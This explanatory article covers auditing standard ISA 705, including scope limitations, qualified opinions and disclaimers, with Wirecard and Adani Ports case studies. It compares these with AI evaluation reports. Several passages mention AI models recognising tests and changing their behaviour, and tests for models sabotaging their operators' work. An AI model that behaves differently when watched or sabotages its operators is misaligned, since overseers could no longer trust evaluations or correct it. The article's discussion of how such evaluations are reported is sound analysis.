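# Scope limitations, qualified opinions and disclaimers of opinion, and their use in AI evaluation reports

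## What an audit opinion and an AI evaluation report tell their readers

An audit opinion is an independent accountant's written conclusion on whether an organisation's financial statements are free of errors large enough to matter. Most opinions are favourable. If the auditor finds a serious error, or cannot get enough evidence to know whether there is one, International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) requires a different opinion in one of three fixed forms. Auditors call an inability to get enough evidence a *scope limitation*. Depending on how far its effects could reach, they respond with a *qualified opinion*, which is favourable except for a stated matter, or a *disclaimer of opinion*, a formal statement that they express no opinion.

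Like audit opinions, the reports that AI developers and outside testers publish give readers a basis for trusting something they cannot inspect themselves. Evidence for these reports can also be missing, because test software breaks, time runs out, or a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. AI evaluation has no generally accepted counterpart to ISA 705.

### Financial statements and the people around them

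Financial statements show what an organisation owns and owes at a given date, and how that changed over a period. A complete set usually has a balance sheet, separate statements of income, cash flows and changes in owners' equity, and notes that explain the figures. The organisation prepares them under a financial reporting framework, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards, which sets the rules for measuring and disclosing each item. A misstatement is a difference between what the statements show and what the framework requires, whether from error or fraud.

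Management prepares the statements and the directors oversee the work. An outside audit firm then examines the result. The readers are shareholders, lenders, suppliers, tax authorities and others who have a stake in the organisation but no access to its books. According to IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the purpose of an audit is to increase those readers' confidence in the statements. (IAASA is the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority, which publishes the Irish edition of the international standards.)

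Management remains responsible for the statements, even though they are audited. Before accepting the work, the auditor must also get management to agree to provide all the relevant information it knows of, supply more on request, and give the auditor unrestricted access to people inside the organisation. Access is therefore a condition of the audit from the start, and an auditor who is later refused access can point to that agreement.

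### Evidence, materiality and reasonable assurance

Audit evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means relevant to the question and reliable. An auditor who sees a higher risk of error needs more evidence, and better evidence can reduce the amount needed, but IAASA cautions that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Evidence includes information that contradicts management as well as information that supports it. Management's refusal to give a representation that the auditor has asked for can also be evidence.

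A misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions that readers make from the financial statements. Materiality depends on both the size and the nature of the item. A small undisclosed payment to a director may matter more to shareholders than a much larger error in classifying office costs. Auditors are not responsible for finding misstatements that are immaterial to the statements as a whole.

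Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that the statements as a whole are free from material misstatement. Auditors reach it by reducing audit risk, which is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on statements that are materially wrong. Audit risk depends on how likely the statements were to be materially wrong before the audit began, and on detection risk, the chance that the auditor's procedures will miss the error. Some auditors express the relationship as a formula, which in its usual textbook form is a simple product:

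audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sees a 50% chance that the inventory figure is materially wrong. Detection risk can then be no higher than 10%, so the auditor needs procedures that would catch at least nine in ten such errors. If the auditor can carry out no procedures on inventory, detection risk is 100% and the audit risk for that figure remains 50%, because skipping a test does nothing to reduce the original risk. These numbers are invented and the formula is crude; IAASA treats risk assessment as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement.

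No audit delivers certainty. Many figures are estimates with a range of acceptable answers. Management may withhold information, deliberately or not, and a well-made forgery can deceive an auditor, who has no legal power of search. The work also has to finish within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Reasonable assurance already allows for these limits, which are common to all audits, so they do not change the opinion. A scope limitation, by contrast, is a specific failure to get evidence in a particular audit. Auditors cannot use the general limits to excuse such a gap. Under auditing standards, difficulty, time and cost are not in themselves valid grounds for omitting a procedure that has no alternative or for accepting evidence that is less than persuasive.

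### The unmodified opinion and the three departures from it

An auditor gives an unmodified opinion after obtaining reasonable assurance and concluding that the statements comply with the framework in all material respects. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 700 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) requires the auditor to write that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the organisation's position, or that they "give a true and fair view" of it, in accordance with the named framework. The opinion appears at the top of the report under the heading "Opinion". Directly below it, under "Basis for Opinion", the auditor must state whether the evidence is sufficient and appropriate to support the opinion.

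A reader of an ordinary favourable report therefore learns both what the auditor concluded about the statements and that the auditor believes the evidence was good enough for that conclusion. The part about evidence is easy to skim past because it looks much the same in every such report. The wording is deliberately consistent, and one reason IAASA gives for this is that it helps readers notice unusual circumstances.

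An unmodified opinion is narrower than many people assume. It does not cover the organisation's future viability or how efficiently management has run it. A company can publish accurate accounts, receive an unmodified opinion and fail the following year without any mistake by the auditor.

The auditor must depart from the unmodified form on finding that the statements are materially misstated, or on failing to get enough evidence to conclude that they are not. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) provides for three modified opinions:

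- A **qualified opinion** is a favourable opinion "except for" a stated matter, either a misstatement or a gap in the evidence, that is material but not pervasive (roughly, one that does not spread through the statements as a whole).
- An **adverse opinion** is an opinion, resting on sufficient evidence, that the statements are materially and pervasively wrong.
- A **disclaimer of opinion** is a statement that the auditor expresses no opinion, usually because the missing evidence could conceal errors that are both material and pervasive.

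Auditors give an adverse opinion when they know that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer when they do not know whether the accounts are wrong. Readers sometimes treat both as bad news, although accounts that receive a disclaimer may turn out to be correct.

### Who issues ISA 705

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international auditing standards, and a separate Public Interest Oversight Board oversees that process. The current version of the standard on modified opinions, *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised)*, took effect for audits of periods ending on or after December 15, 2016.

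Most countries require auditors to follow the international standards or a national edition of them, though the standards' legal status varies. In Australia, auditing standards are legislative instruments made by the AUASB (AUASB, 2025). In Ireland, IAASA publishes an edition that combines the international text with material from the United Kingdom's Financial Reporting Council and passages on Irish law.

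Ireland reissued its version of ISA 705 in May 2026, for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though auditors may adopt it early. The new version does not change the approach to missing evidence. IAASA's *Narrow Scope Revisions to the ISAs (Ireland) and ISQMs (Ireland)* (2026) lists 18 auditing standards and two quality-management standards that the authority revised together. A main change was to replace the term "listed entity" with "publicly traded entity", as the international board had done a year earlier. In ISA 705, IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs, and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025) changed only the descriptions of the imaginary companies in the sample reports. Singapore has amended its standards in the same way, according to ISCA, its institute of chartered accountants.

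Larger changes may come in the standards that ISA 705 depends on. The IAASB has consulted on revising ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, and its *Summary Work Plan 2024 2027* (2026) schedules work on ISA 320, the materiality standard, to begin in 2027.

### AI evaluation reports and their writers

An AI evaluation report describes tests of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Testers may check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, whether it deceives its operators, or whether users can talk it out of refusing a request. Customers, investors, insurers and policymakers read the results, but few could repeat the tests.

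Developers write many of these reports themselves. The best-known kind is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. Outside testers include private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that testing by these two government bodies before release has identified safety problems that developers then addressed. It also notes that system cards often refer to outside findings, so one document can contain the work of several testers who had different degrees of access.

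Outside AI evaluators lack the financial auditor's agreed right to all relevant information. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, reports that most of them work from public information and publicly available products. Those with deeper access get it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers seldom learn the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. The paper advocates more outside scrutiny, but several of its contributors come from evaluation organisations and know these arrangements first-hand.

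*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving evaluators a position closer to an auditor's. They would work within the developer on a continuing basis, with the same access as staff who do comparable risk assessments. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, subject to narrowly defined redactions. This is a recommendation to developers, and better access alone would not settle how an evaluator should report a test that failed.

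### Measuring a system and judging a claim about it

The term "AI evaluation" is used for two quite different activities. In one, the evaluator measures something, for example by giving a model 100 hacking exercises and reporting that it solved 37. In the other, the evaluator judges someone else's claim. A developer might state that its model could not give meaningful help to an attacker, and the evaluator would examine the developer's evidence and report whether it supports that statement.

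Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use *evaluation* for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations that run them, and *verification* for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. They define an audit of an AI developer as including both and requiring deep access to non-public information.

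Outsiders can also take part without doing either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' written safety policies, gave one developer 25% for third-party vetting of its test protocols. The developer had some process for gathering outside input, but the graders wanted outsiders to validate the protocols and so hold it accountable, which supplying information does not do.

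| Document | Who makes the claim | What the writer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Management, in the financial statements | An opinion on management's statements |
| System card | The developer | The developer's own tests and its own conclusions |
| Outside capability measurement | The evaluator | A measured result |
| Outside review of a safety claim | The developer | A judgement on whether the evidence supports the claim |

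A financial audit reviews someone else's claim, so ISA 705 applies most naturally to outside reviews of safety claims. A system card is more like the financial statements than the auditor's report, because the organisation being examined wrote it. ISA 705 fits capability measurements least well, because a grade such as "qualified" must apply to a conclusion, and a score of 37 out of 100 is not an opinion until somebody states the conclusion it supports.

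Financial auditors also have a reporting framework to audit against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing AI developers would need meaningful safety and security standards to serve the same purpose. Their four AI Assurance Levels instead rank audits by how much the auditor checks directly and how much the auditor takes on trust from the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best of current practice at the lowest level. A reader who knows an audit's level knows how thoroughly the auditor checked in general, but would still need to be told what happened to a particular test.

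Evaluators can truthfully report that they found no sign of a new model sabotaging its operators' work in several different situations. They may have run 500 trials under realistic conditions and seen no sabotage. They may have run the trials and then discovered that the software had failed to record half the model's actions, or that the model had recognised the exercise as a test, which makes its good conduct there weak evidence of its conduct elsewhere. Or the developer may have granted access four days before release, and nobody ran the sabotage test. An auditor whose test of a material item failed or never took place, and who had no other way to get the evidence, could not give an unmodified opinion. The evaluators can publish their statement as it stands, and a customer deciding whether to give the model access to its systems cannot tell from it whether the model passed the test, the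 test didn't work, or nobody ran it.

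## When missing evidence becomes a scope limitation

A scope limitation is an inability to obtain sufficient appropriate audit evidence, so it depends on the evidence an auditor ends up with rather than on which tests were performed. Having to abandon a planned test does not always create a scope limitation, and an auditor who completes every planned test may still have a serious one.

The gap must also be large enough to hide a material misstatement. Losing a year's sales records very likely meets this condition, but losing a taxi receipt does not.

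### Three sources of missing evidence

IAASA's edition of ISA 705 groups the causes under three headings, with examples of each.

The first is circumstances beyond the entity's control. The accounting records may have been destroyed, or a government may have indefinitely seized the records of one part of a group of companies. Management may want the auditor to see the evidence but be unable to produce it.

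The nature or timing of the auditor's work can also leave a gap in the evidence. A company may appoint its auditor in February, too late to watch staff count the stock on 31 December. Or it may own a large stake in another business and have to include a share of that business's profit in its accounts (the equity method). The auditor may not have adequate information about the other business's finances to check that share. IAASA's remaining example concerns internal controls, the checks a company builds into its systems. An online retailer might process millions of small sales that exist only as electronic entries. Testing a sample of recorded sales would not reveal sales that the system never recorded, so the auditor also needs evidence that the controls worked. If they did not, testing more recorded sales would not supply the missing evidence.

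Finally, management may impose a limit, such as barring the auditor from the stock count or from writing to ask a customer or bank to confirm a balance. IAASA calls such a request an external confirmation. It is valuable because the answer comes from someone outside the company.

A missed stock count appears under two of these headings because the auditor may have arrived too late or management may have locked the warehouse. The auditor lacks the same evidence about the same figure in either case, but the cause matters because a limit imposed by management triggers extra duties and may reveal something about management.

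### Alternative procedures

An auditor who cannot perform one procedure must consider whether another would supply the evidence. If one does, there is no scope limitation under IAASA's rule, and the opinion need not change.

Take the auditor appointed in February. She counts 900 machines in the warehouse on 15 February. The company's records show that it received 300 machines and shipped 450 between the year-end and that date. Working backwards, she can estimate the stock on 31 December:

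900 − 300 + 450 = 1,050 machines

If the financial statements also show 1,050, she has evidence for the year-end quantity without having seen the year-end count. But the calculation depends on the accuracy of the delivery and shipping records, so she would need to test those, perhaps against suppliers' invoices and carriers' receipts. If the company kept no reliable records of goods coming in and out, she can infer little about December from the February count, and the limitation remains.

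This rule prevents auditors from qualifying opinions over inconveniences or accepting inadequate substitutes for missing evidence. The substitute evidence must be of adequate quality and address the same question for the same period. A letter from management stating that the warehouse held 1,050 machines would be easy to obtain but would not replace a count.

### When management imposes the limit

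Management may go back on the access it agreed to at the start of the audit. If it imposes a limit that the auditor thinks likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, paragraphs 11 to 14 of ISA 705 set out what the auditor must do:

1. Ask management to remove the limit.
2. If management refuses, tell those charged with governance (usually the directors or their audit committee), unless all of them also manage the company. The auditor must also determine whether alternative procedures can supply the evidence.
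3. If they cannot, judge how far any undetected errors might reach. If the possible effects are material but not pervasive, qualify the opinion.
4. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, withdraw from the audit where this is practicable and the law allows it. Otherwise, disclaim an opinion.

Suppose management will not let the auditor contact the company's largest customer, which supposedly owes it £8 million. The finance director says a letter would upset a delicate negotiation. The auditor asks him to reconsider, then takes the matter to the audit committee, which may overrule him. Meanwhile, the auditor can use statements obtained from the bank to check whether the customer paid after the year-end. If the customer paid the £8 million against the right invoices, the refusal has caused no scope limitation, although the auditor may still wonder about the reason for it.

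Withdrawal comes before a disclaimer here only because management imposed the limit. When a fire destroys the records and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor disclaims. A plausible reason is that an auditor can keep working with management after a fire, but has less reason to do so when management is obstructing the audit. IAASA notes that a management-imposed limit may affect whether the auditor should continue the engagement.

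When an auditor withdraws, readers get no audit report explaining the problem. The standard partly addresses this by requiring the auditor, before leaving, to tell those charged with governance about any misstatements already found that would have led to a modified opinion. Law or professional rules may also require a report to regulators or owners. In Ireland, an auditor who leaves office generally has to notify IAASA within a month and give the reason for resigning, even if there is nothing to report to shareholders or creditors.

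The law may prevent auditors from withdrawing, either by requiring them to finish, as it may for auditors of public bodies, or by prohibiting them from leaving before the end of a fixed term. An auditor who has nearly finished may choose to complete as much of the work as possible, issue a disclaimer that explains the scope limitation, and then resign. British auditors follow the same sequence under the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705* (2016).

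### What a refusal suggests about fraud

IAASA also warns that a limit imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. A manager with a false figure to hide usually has a much stronger motive to block a test than an honest manager does, because the test would expose the figure.

Barring the auditor from a stock count is stronger evidence that management knows the inventory figure is false when honest managements rarely do it. Suppose that at 5 companies in every 100, management knows that the figure is materially false. Suppose 60% of those managements would bar the auditor, and 4% of the others would do so for innocent reasons. Among 100 companies, 3 dishonest managements and about 4 honest ones would then refuse, so a refusal would raise the chance of a known falsehood from 5% to about 44%. If 30% of honest managements also refused, perhaps because the warehouse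 held dangerous chemicals, a refusal would raise the chance only to about 10%.

These numbers are invented, and real auditors do not have such precise rates. A refusal is informative to the extent that honest managers seldom refuse. But floods strike honest and dishonest companies alike, so a genuine flood that destroys the stock records leaves the chance at 5%.

In the audit-risk formula, a suspicious refusal therefore leaves detection risk high and also increases the other term, the risk that the figure was wrong to begin with. The effect may extend beyond inventory, because the auditor relies on management's explanations and documents throughout the accounts. Still, a refusal is evidence about risk and falls well short of proof. The auditor has to ask why management refused and whether the explanation is credible.

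### KPMG's investigation of Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the country's main share index. In 2019 the *Financial Times* published articles questioning whether much of its revenue was real. That October, Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the executives, hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. Another firm, EY, remained the company's auditor.

KPMG's investigation of Wirecard was not an audit under the international standards, so ISA 705 did not govern its conclusions. *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (27 April 2020) gave no opinion on Wirecard's accounts and did not assess whether its findings were material to them. KPMG sometimes demanded more evidence than an auditor would, because it wanted to trace chains of transactions back to their origin. The case still shows in unusual detail how evidence can fail to arrive.

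The main dispute was over *third-party acquiring*. Wirecard referred merchants to three partner companies, which processed the merchants' card payments. Wirecard recorded the merchants' fees as revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost, and the partners owed it the difference. The *Financial Times*, citing an internal spreadsheet, had reported that the three partners accounted for just over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

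KPMG planned to test the revenue for 2016 to 2018 in several ways. It wanted to rebuild the totals from the original card transactions and to see the partners' contracts with the merchants, but it received neither the transaction data nor the contracts. It also tried to trace the partners' payments. According to Wirecard's books, most of these, about €1 billion, had gone into escrow accounts that a trustee held as security against losses. KPMG asked for statements or confirmations from the bank that held the accounts, which it considered absolutely necessary to prove that the funds existed. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and, KPMG learned, no longer answered the company's requests.

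KPMG had balance confirmations from the trustee, but each gave a single total with no individual payments, and Wirecard had adjusted its books to each new total in one entry, so nobody could match a payment to the debt it supposedly settled. By contrast, KPMG could verify another €85 million that partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank, because it had the bank statements.

KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenue existed or whether the amount was correct. It called this "an obstacle to the investigation" and attributed it mainly to the partners' unwillingness to take part fully and openly, together with weaknesses in Wirecard's internal organisation.

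Wirecard had also contributed by supplying some documents months late and others not at all, and by repeatedly postponing interviews with important staff. Almost everything it handed over was an electronic copy that KPMG could not authenticate. The executives never signed the final representation letter KPMG requested. When KPMG asked for minutes of the quarterly meetings at which Wirecard and its partners had checked the figures, the company replied that no formal minutes existed for the years before 2018. EY then supplied minutes for 2016 and 2017, four days before KPMG's report.

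An auditor faced with these facts would have had trouble choosing among ISA 705's three sources of scope limitation. A partner's refusal to share data looks like a circumstance beyond the company's control, and Wirecard did say that regulation and data protection rules kept it from directly accessing data in partners' systems. Late documents and repeatedly postponed interviews look more like limits imposed by management. To decide between them, the auditor would have had to rely partly on what management said about its partners.

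The substitutes KPMG tried also show how demanding the rule on alternative procedures is. Wirecard had moved its processing to its own platform during 2019, and gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December of that year. KPMG's totals came within 0.017% of those in the partners' statements, but KPMG had not finished its checks and said it would draw no conclusions from December 2019 about 2016 to 2018, the years in question.

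The evidence for the money itself had a different weakness. A new trustee had taken over in December 2019, using accounts at two other banks. The account statements KPMG saw did not mention Wirecard, but scanned bank confirmations addressed to EY named Wirecard companies as the owners of the funds, and an employee at one bank branch told KPMG the same thing in person. KPMG would not judge the scans reliable without confirmation directly from the banks' responsible departments. The pandemic had delayed that confirmation.

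Wirecard described the outcome very differently. Its *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), issued on 28 April, reported that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery and nothing that required changes to the 2016 to 2018 accounts, but acknowledged that KPMG had not obtained all the data needed to prove the revenue to a forensic standard. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), issued five days later, went further.

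| Subject | What KPMG reported | How Wirecard described it on 3 May |
|---|---|---|
| Partner revenue, 2016–2018 | It could neither confirm nor rule out that the revenue existed | The amount and existence of the revenue "were confirmed" to the standard of an annual audit |
| Customers | It could not verify the 34 customers named in the press. It found 32 of 33 companies on a 2019 list in official registers | KPMG verified 97% of client relationships "beyond doubt" |
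| December 2019 data | Unfinished analysis had so far raised no significant doubts about authenticity | There was no reason to doubt the data's authenticity |

The 97% is 32 divided by 33. Finding a company in a register shows only that it exists, not that it was a customer in 2016 or that it paid Wirecard anything.

Wirecard argued that a forensic investigation requires more evidence than an annual audit, and that the documents were good enough for an audit. KPMG agreed that an investigation requires more evidence. But it had expressly declined to give any assurance about the annual accounts, so its report could not confirm revenue to an auditor's standard. EY, the company's auditor, had not finished its work on the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard postponed their release the day it announced KPMG's results.

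Investors took the missing evidence more seriously than the company had, and Wirecard's shares fell 26%, erasing more than €4 billion of market value. EY had read a draft of KPMG's report the day before publication and warned that, on paper, KPMG had been unable to account for roughly half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its operating profit, according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting.

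On 18 June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that its auditor, EY, could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets. Four days later it said that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. Wirecard could no longer blame the gap in evidence on forensic standards, because EY had found a gap in an ordinary audit. KPMG's April conclusion was still right for the evidence it had, because KPMG had not shown that the revenue was false but had refused to treat missing proof as a clean result.

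### Deloitte's audit of Adani Ports

In early 2023 the short seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when its targets' share prices fall, published allegations against India's Adani group. Some concerned undisclosed dealings with related parties, which are people or companies closely tied to the business, for example through common ownership or control. Accounting rules require companies to disclose such dealings because the two sides may not have bargained independently. Even if every payment to a contractor is genuine, what the accounts must show can therefore depend on whether the contractor is a related party.

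Deloitte Haskins & Sells, the Indian Deloitte firm, audited Adani Ports under India's own auditing standards, which follow the international ones closely. Adani Ports' *Outcome of Board Meeting held on 30th May, 2023* (2023) includes the firm's qualified opinion on the group's results for the year to March 2023. Deloitte described three sets of dealings in which the group had told it that the other side was unrelated:

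- A construction contractor owed the group a net 37.5 billion rupees, mostly deposits and advances that the group had paid it. The contractor belonged to the same corporate family as a party named in the Hindenburg report. Deposits of about 2.5 billion rupees related to projects that had not started.
- The group had financing transactions with certain other parties named in the report. The parties had settled all the balances by the year-end.
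- After the year-end, the group cut the price of an unfinished container terminal in Myanmar from $260 million to $30 million and sold it to a company registered in Anguilla. It recorded a loss of about 12.7 billion rupees.

The group relied on its own evaluation of the allegations and a law firm's memorandum, but Deloitte decided that this evaluation was not sufficient appropriate audit evidence. The group had not considered an independent external examination necessary, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, had not finished its investigation. Deloitte therefore could not say whether these "or any other transactions" might require changes to the accounts, or whether the group had complied with the law. Kishnadwala (2023), in *From Published Accounts*, a column in an Indian accountants' journal, also treats the case as one of insufficient evidence.

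Deloitte did not report that management had blocked a test. According to the company, the firm later confirmed that it had received all the information it needed from management about Adani Ports. A scope limitation can still exist, because whether two companies are related may depend on ownership records and private arrangements that the audited company does not hold, or does not admit to holding. The missing evidence included SEBI's findings, which were outside the company's control, and an independent examination, which management had chosen not to commission. That choice was less obstructive than refusing auditors access to a warehouse, but it left Deloitte with little besides the group's own account and its lawyers' views.

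Adani Ports made no adjustment to its figures. It said that the contractor had worked for it for more than a decade and had always returned deposits when due, and that a law firm had confirmed that the two were unrelated. It attributed the lower Myanmar price to US sanctions and the urgency of selling, and said that two independent valuers had reassessed the asset. It also said that a committee of experts appointed by India's Supreme Court had found no regulatory failures and that SEBI's work was continuing. Accounting Today's *Deloitte flags holes in Adani Ports deals, cites need for review* reports that managers told analysts Deloitte had qualified its opinion because the official investigation was still open. Deloitte had also judged the company's own evidence inadequate.

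Deloitte resigned as Adani Ports' auditor on 12 August 2023, about a year into a new five-year term. In its resignation letter, quoted in The Wire's *Deloitte Resigns as the Statutory Auditors of Adani Ports*, Deloitte said it was leaving because it did not audit "a substantial number of other Adani group companies". Business Insider India reported that Deloitte also noted in the letter that it had qualified its reports for the quarters to March and June. In Adani Ports' *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2023), the chairman of the company's audit committee called Deloitte's grounds for leaving neither convincing nor sufficient, and said that the company had no authority to recommend auditors for other listed companies in the group.

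Judging by the reason Deloitte gave, its resignation was not the withdrawal that ISA 705 prescribes when management imposes a pervasive limit on the audit. Deloitte had already completed the annual audit and issued a qualified opinion. It had also mentioned its limited role in the wider group in its May report, but had not modified its opinion for that reason. The stated reason is still somewhat connected to the evidence problem, because an auditor of one group company cannot readily examine a contractor's or lender's dealings with the others.

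The evidence was still missing after Adani Ports changed auditors. The audit committee's chairman had been "fully confident" that the company would resolve the outstanding matters in its September 2023 filing. On 2 May 2024 the new auditor, MSKA & Associates, also gave a qualified opinion (Adani Ports, *Outcome of Board Meeting held on 2nd May, 2024*, 2024). SEBI had still not finished its investigation, and MSKA could not say what effect the outcome might have on the accounts.

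## How auditors choose between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer

Deloitte and MSKA both gave Adani Ports a qualified opinion, although ISA 705 also provides for a disclaimer when evidence is missing. An auditor chooses between the two by judging how widely any undetected errors could affect the financial statements.

### The opinion table

IAASA's edition of ISA 705 sets out the choice in a table in paragraph A1. The same table is in the South African audit regulator IRBA's copy of the international text, *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*.

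| What the auditor faces | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statements are materially misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot obtain sufficient appropriate evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The top row covers errors the auditor has found. In one of IAASA's sample reports, a company values its stock at cost, although accounting rules require the lower of cost and what the stock would fetch. The auditor can calculate the necessary write-down and tell readers which figures it would change. The rest of the accounts are sound, so the opinion is qualified.

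In another sample, a group leaves a newly acquired subsidiary out of its consolidated accounts, which should present the parent and its subsidiaries as a single business. The auditor gives an adverse opinion even though nobody has worked out the size of the effect, because there is enough evidence that the rules required consolidation and that including the subsidiary would have materially changed many of the figures.

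The bottom row covers cases where the auditor lacks some evidence and does not know whether there is an error. The auditor therefore chooses the column based on the worst error that could plausibly have gone undetected because of the missing evidence.

Missing evidence never leads to an adverse opinion, because paragraph 8 allows one only when the auditor has sufficient appropriate evidence of the misstatements. An auditor who cannot get into a warehouse may strongly suspect that it is empty, but suspicion does not meet that requirement. If she later gets in and finds it empty, the case moves to the top row and an adverse opinion becomes possible.

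One audit can involve both rows. *中国注册会计师审计准则问题解答第 16 号* (2021), a question-and-answer guide from the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants (CICPA), describes a company that withholds records for its inventory, payables, cost of sales and several other items. The auditor also finds that the company has misstated a large financial investment. Because the missing records could conceal pervasive misstatements, the auditor disclaims an opinion, but must still tell readers about the known misstatement.

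### Uncertain outcomes and missing evidence

Before using the table, the auditor has to decide whether either row applies. A lawsuit with an unknown outcome is an uncertainty about the future, though it can look like missing evidence.

*Completion and Reporting* (Morgan, 2022), an article for CPA Ireland exam candidates, describes a company with a pre-tax profit of €3.1 million that faces a claim for €6.5 million. Its solicitors cannot say whether it will win. Accounting rules require the company to record a liability only if it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount reliably, so it describes the claim in a note instead. The auditor has read the correspondence and heard from the solicitors, and she agrees with the note. Although the claim is more than twice the year's profit, she gives an unmodified opinion, because the accounts contain no error and she has all the evidence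 that anyone could have supplied. She adds a paragraph to her report drawing attention to the note.

CICPA likewise says, in general terms, that uncertainty does not necessarily limit the scope of an audit. Management must base its estimates on the reliable information available when it prepares the accounts, and the auditor must judge whether those estimates are reasonable. The guide warns auditors not to avoid that judgement by treating every uncertain item as a gap in the evidence.

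In one of its examples, tax inspectors are examining a company's dealings with related businesses. The auditor, helped by a tax specialist, estimates a range for the extra tax and proposes an adjustment. Management refuses to record anything because the inspectors have not finished. If the auditor has enough information to conclude that the accounts are materially wrong, the case belongs in the top row, and the opinion is qualified or adverse.

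In a contrasting example, a company's legal representative guaranteed other businesses' debts in the company's name without permission, and has since disappeared. Management cannot tell whether he signed more guarantees, and the auditor cannot check that the list of known ones is complete. Because the missing evidence is about something that has already happened, the auditor must choose between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer.

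### The three tests for "pervasive"

Under IAASA's definition, an effect is pervasive if the auditor judges that it meets any one of three conditions. The Chinese standard uses the same three conditions, and CICPA gives examples of each.

An effect is pervasive if it is *not confined to specific elements, accounts or items*. Affecting more than one line is not enough, because in double-entry bookkeeping every error affects at least two. If a company sets aside too little for customers who will not pay, both its receivables and its losses are wrong, but CICPA would not normally call the error pervasive. It would if the company had also overvalued its goodwill, fixed assets and inventory.

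The same test applies to investments that an auditor cannot examine. CICPA suggests a qualified opinion for an important associate that does not make up a main part of the accounts, and a disclaimer for an important subsidiary. An associate is a business that the investor influences but does not control. The investor normally records it as one asset and one share of profit, so errors in the associate's books can affect only a few of the investor's figures. The group adds a subsidiary's sales, wages, debts and other items line by line to its own, so errors in a major subsidiary's books could distort most of the consolidated accounts.

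An auditor may still have to disclaim after a group sells a subsidiary she could not examine. Suppose she disclaimed last year and the group sells the subsidiary this December. The year-end balance sheet no longer includes it, but the group's figures still include almost a full year of its sales, costs and cash flows. She also cannot verify the profit or loss on the sale, because it depends on the subsidiary's book value. CICPA's view is that she should disclaim again. If the group had sold the subsidiary on 1 January, it would affect the current year's figures only through the profit or loss on the sale. Last year's figures, shown for comparison, would still be doubtful, but the auditor might then give a qualified opinion instead of a disclaimer.

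The second condition covers effects that are confined to specific items but *represent or could represent a substantial proportion* of the financial statements. In one CICPA example, unfinished construction makes up 80% of the assets of a company that is still being set up. In another, a single asset makes up more than 60% of a company's total assets, and a heavy loss recorded on it is the main reason for the company's overall loss that year. In both cases the auditor cannot get evidence about the item and disclaims an opinion.

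IAASA does not put a number on "substantial". Morgan gives "50% or more of a particular account balance" as an example, but this is hard to reconcile with the definition, which refers to a proportion of the financial statements. It is also hard to reconcile with one of Morgan's own cases, in which a computer virus destroys a clothing retailer's stock records and the directors cannot support their estimate of €1.95 million, about 12.7% of pre-tax profit. The auditor has no adequate evidence for any of the inventory balance, yet Morgan recommends a qualified opinion because the problem is isolated to inventory. That makes sense if inventory is compared with the accounts as a whole, but the 50% rule, taken literally, would lead to a disclaimer.

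CICPA reaches a different result for a manufacturer with incomplete and inaccurate stock records. The auditor cannot verify the stock at either end of the year or its movements in between. Those movements also affect sales, cost of sales, tax, and amounts owed by customers and to suppliers, so CICPA considers the possible effects pervasive. Auditors therefore have to trace how much of the business the unreliable records support, because knowing that the problem is in inventory is not enough to choose an opinion.

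The third condition concerns *disclosures fundamental to users' understanding* of the accounts. The usual example is going concern, the assumption that a business will keep operating for the foreseeable future. A company must explain any serious doubt about this. CICPA points to two sample reports on a company that failed to do so. In the first, the notes describe the company's loans and when they fall due, but not what will happen if it cannot refinance them, and the auditor gives a qualified opinion. In the second, the notes omit the explanation altogether, and the auditor gives an adverse opinion. In both, the auditor knows that the notes are misstated. The case of the missing legal representative illustrates the same condition when evidence is missing, because an unknown number of guarantees could make the note on the company's obligations badly misleading.

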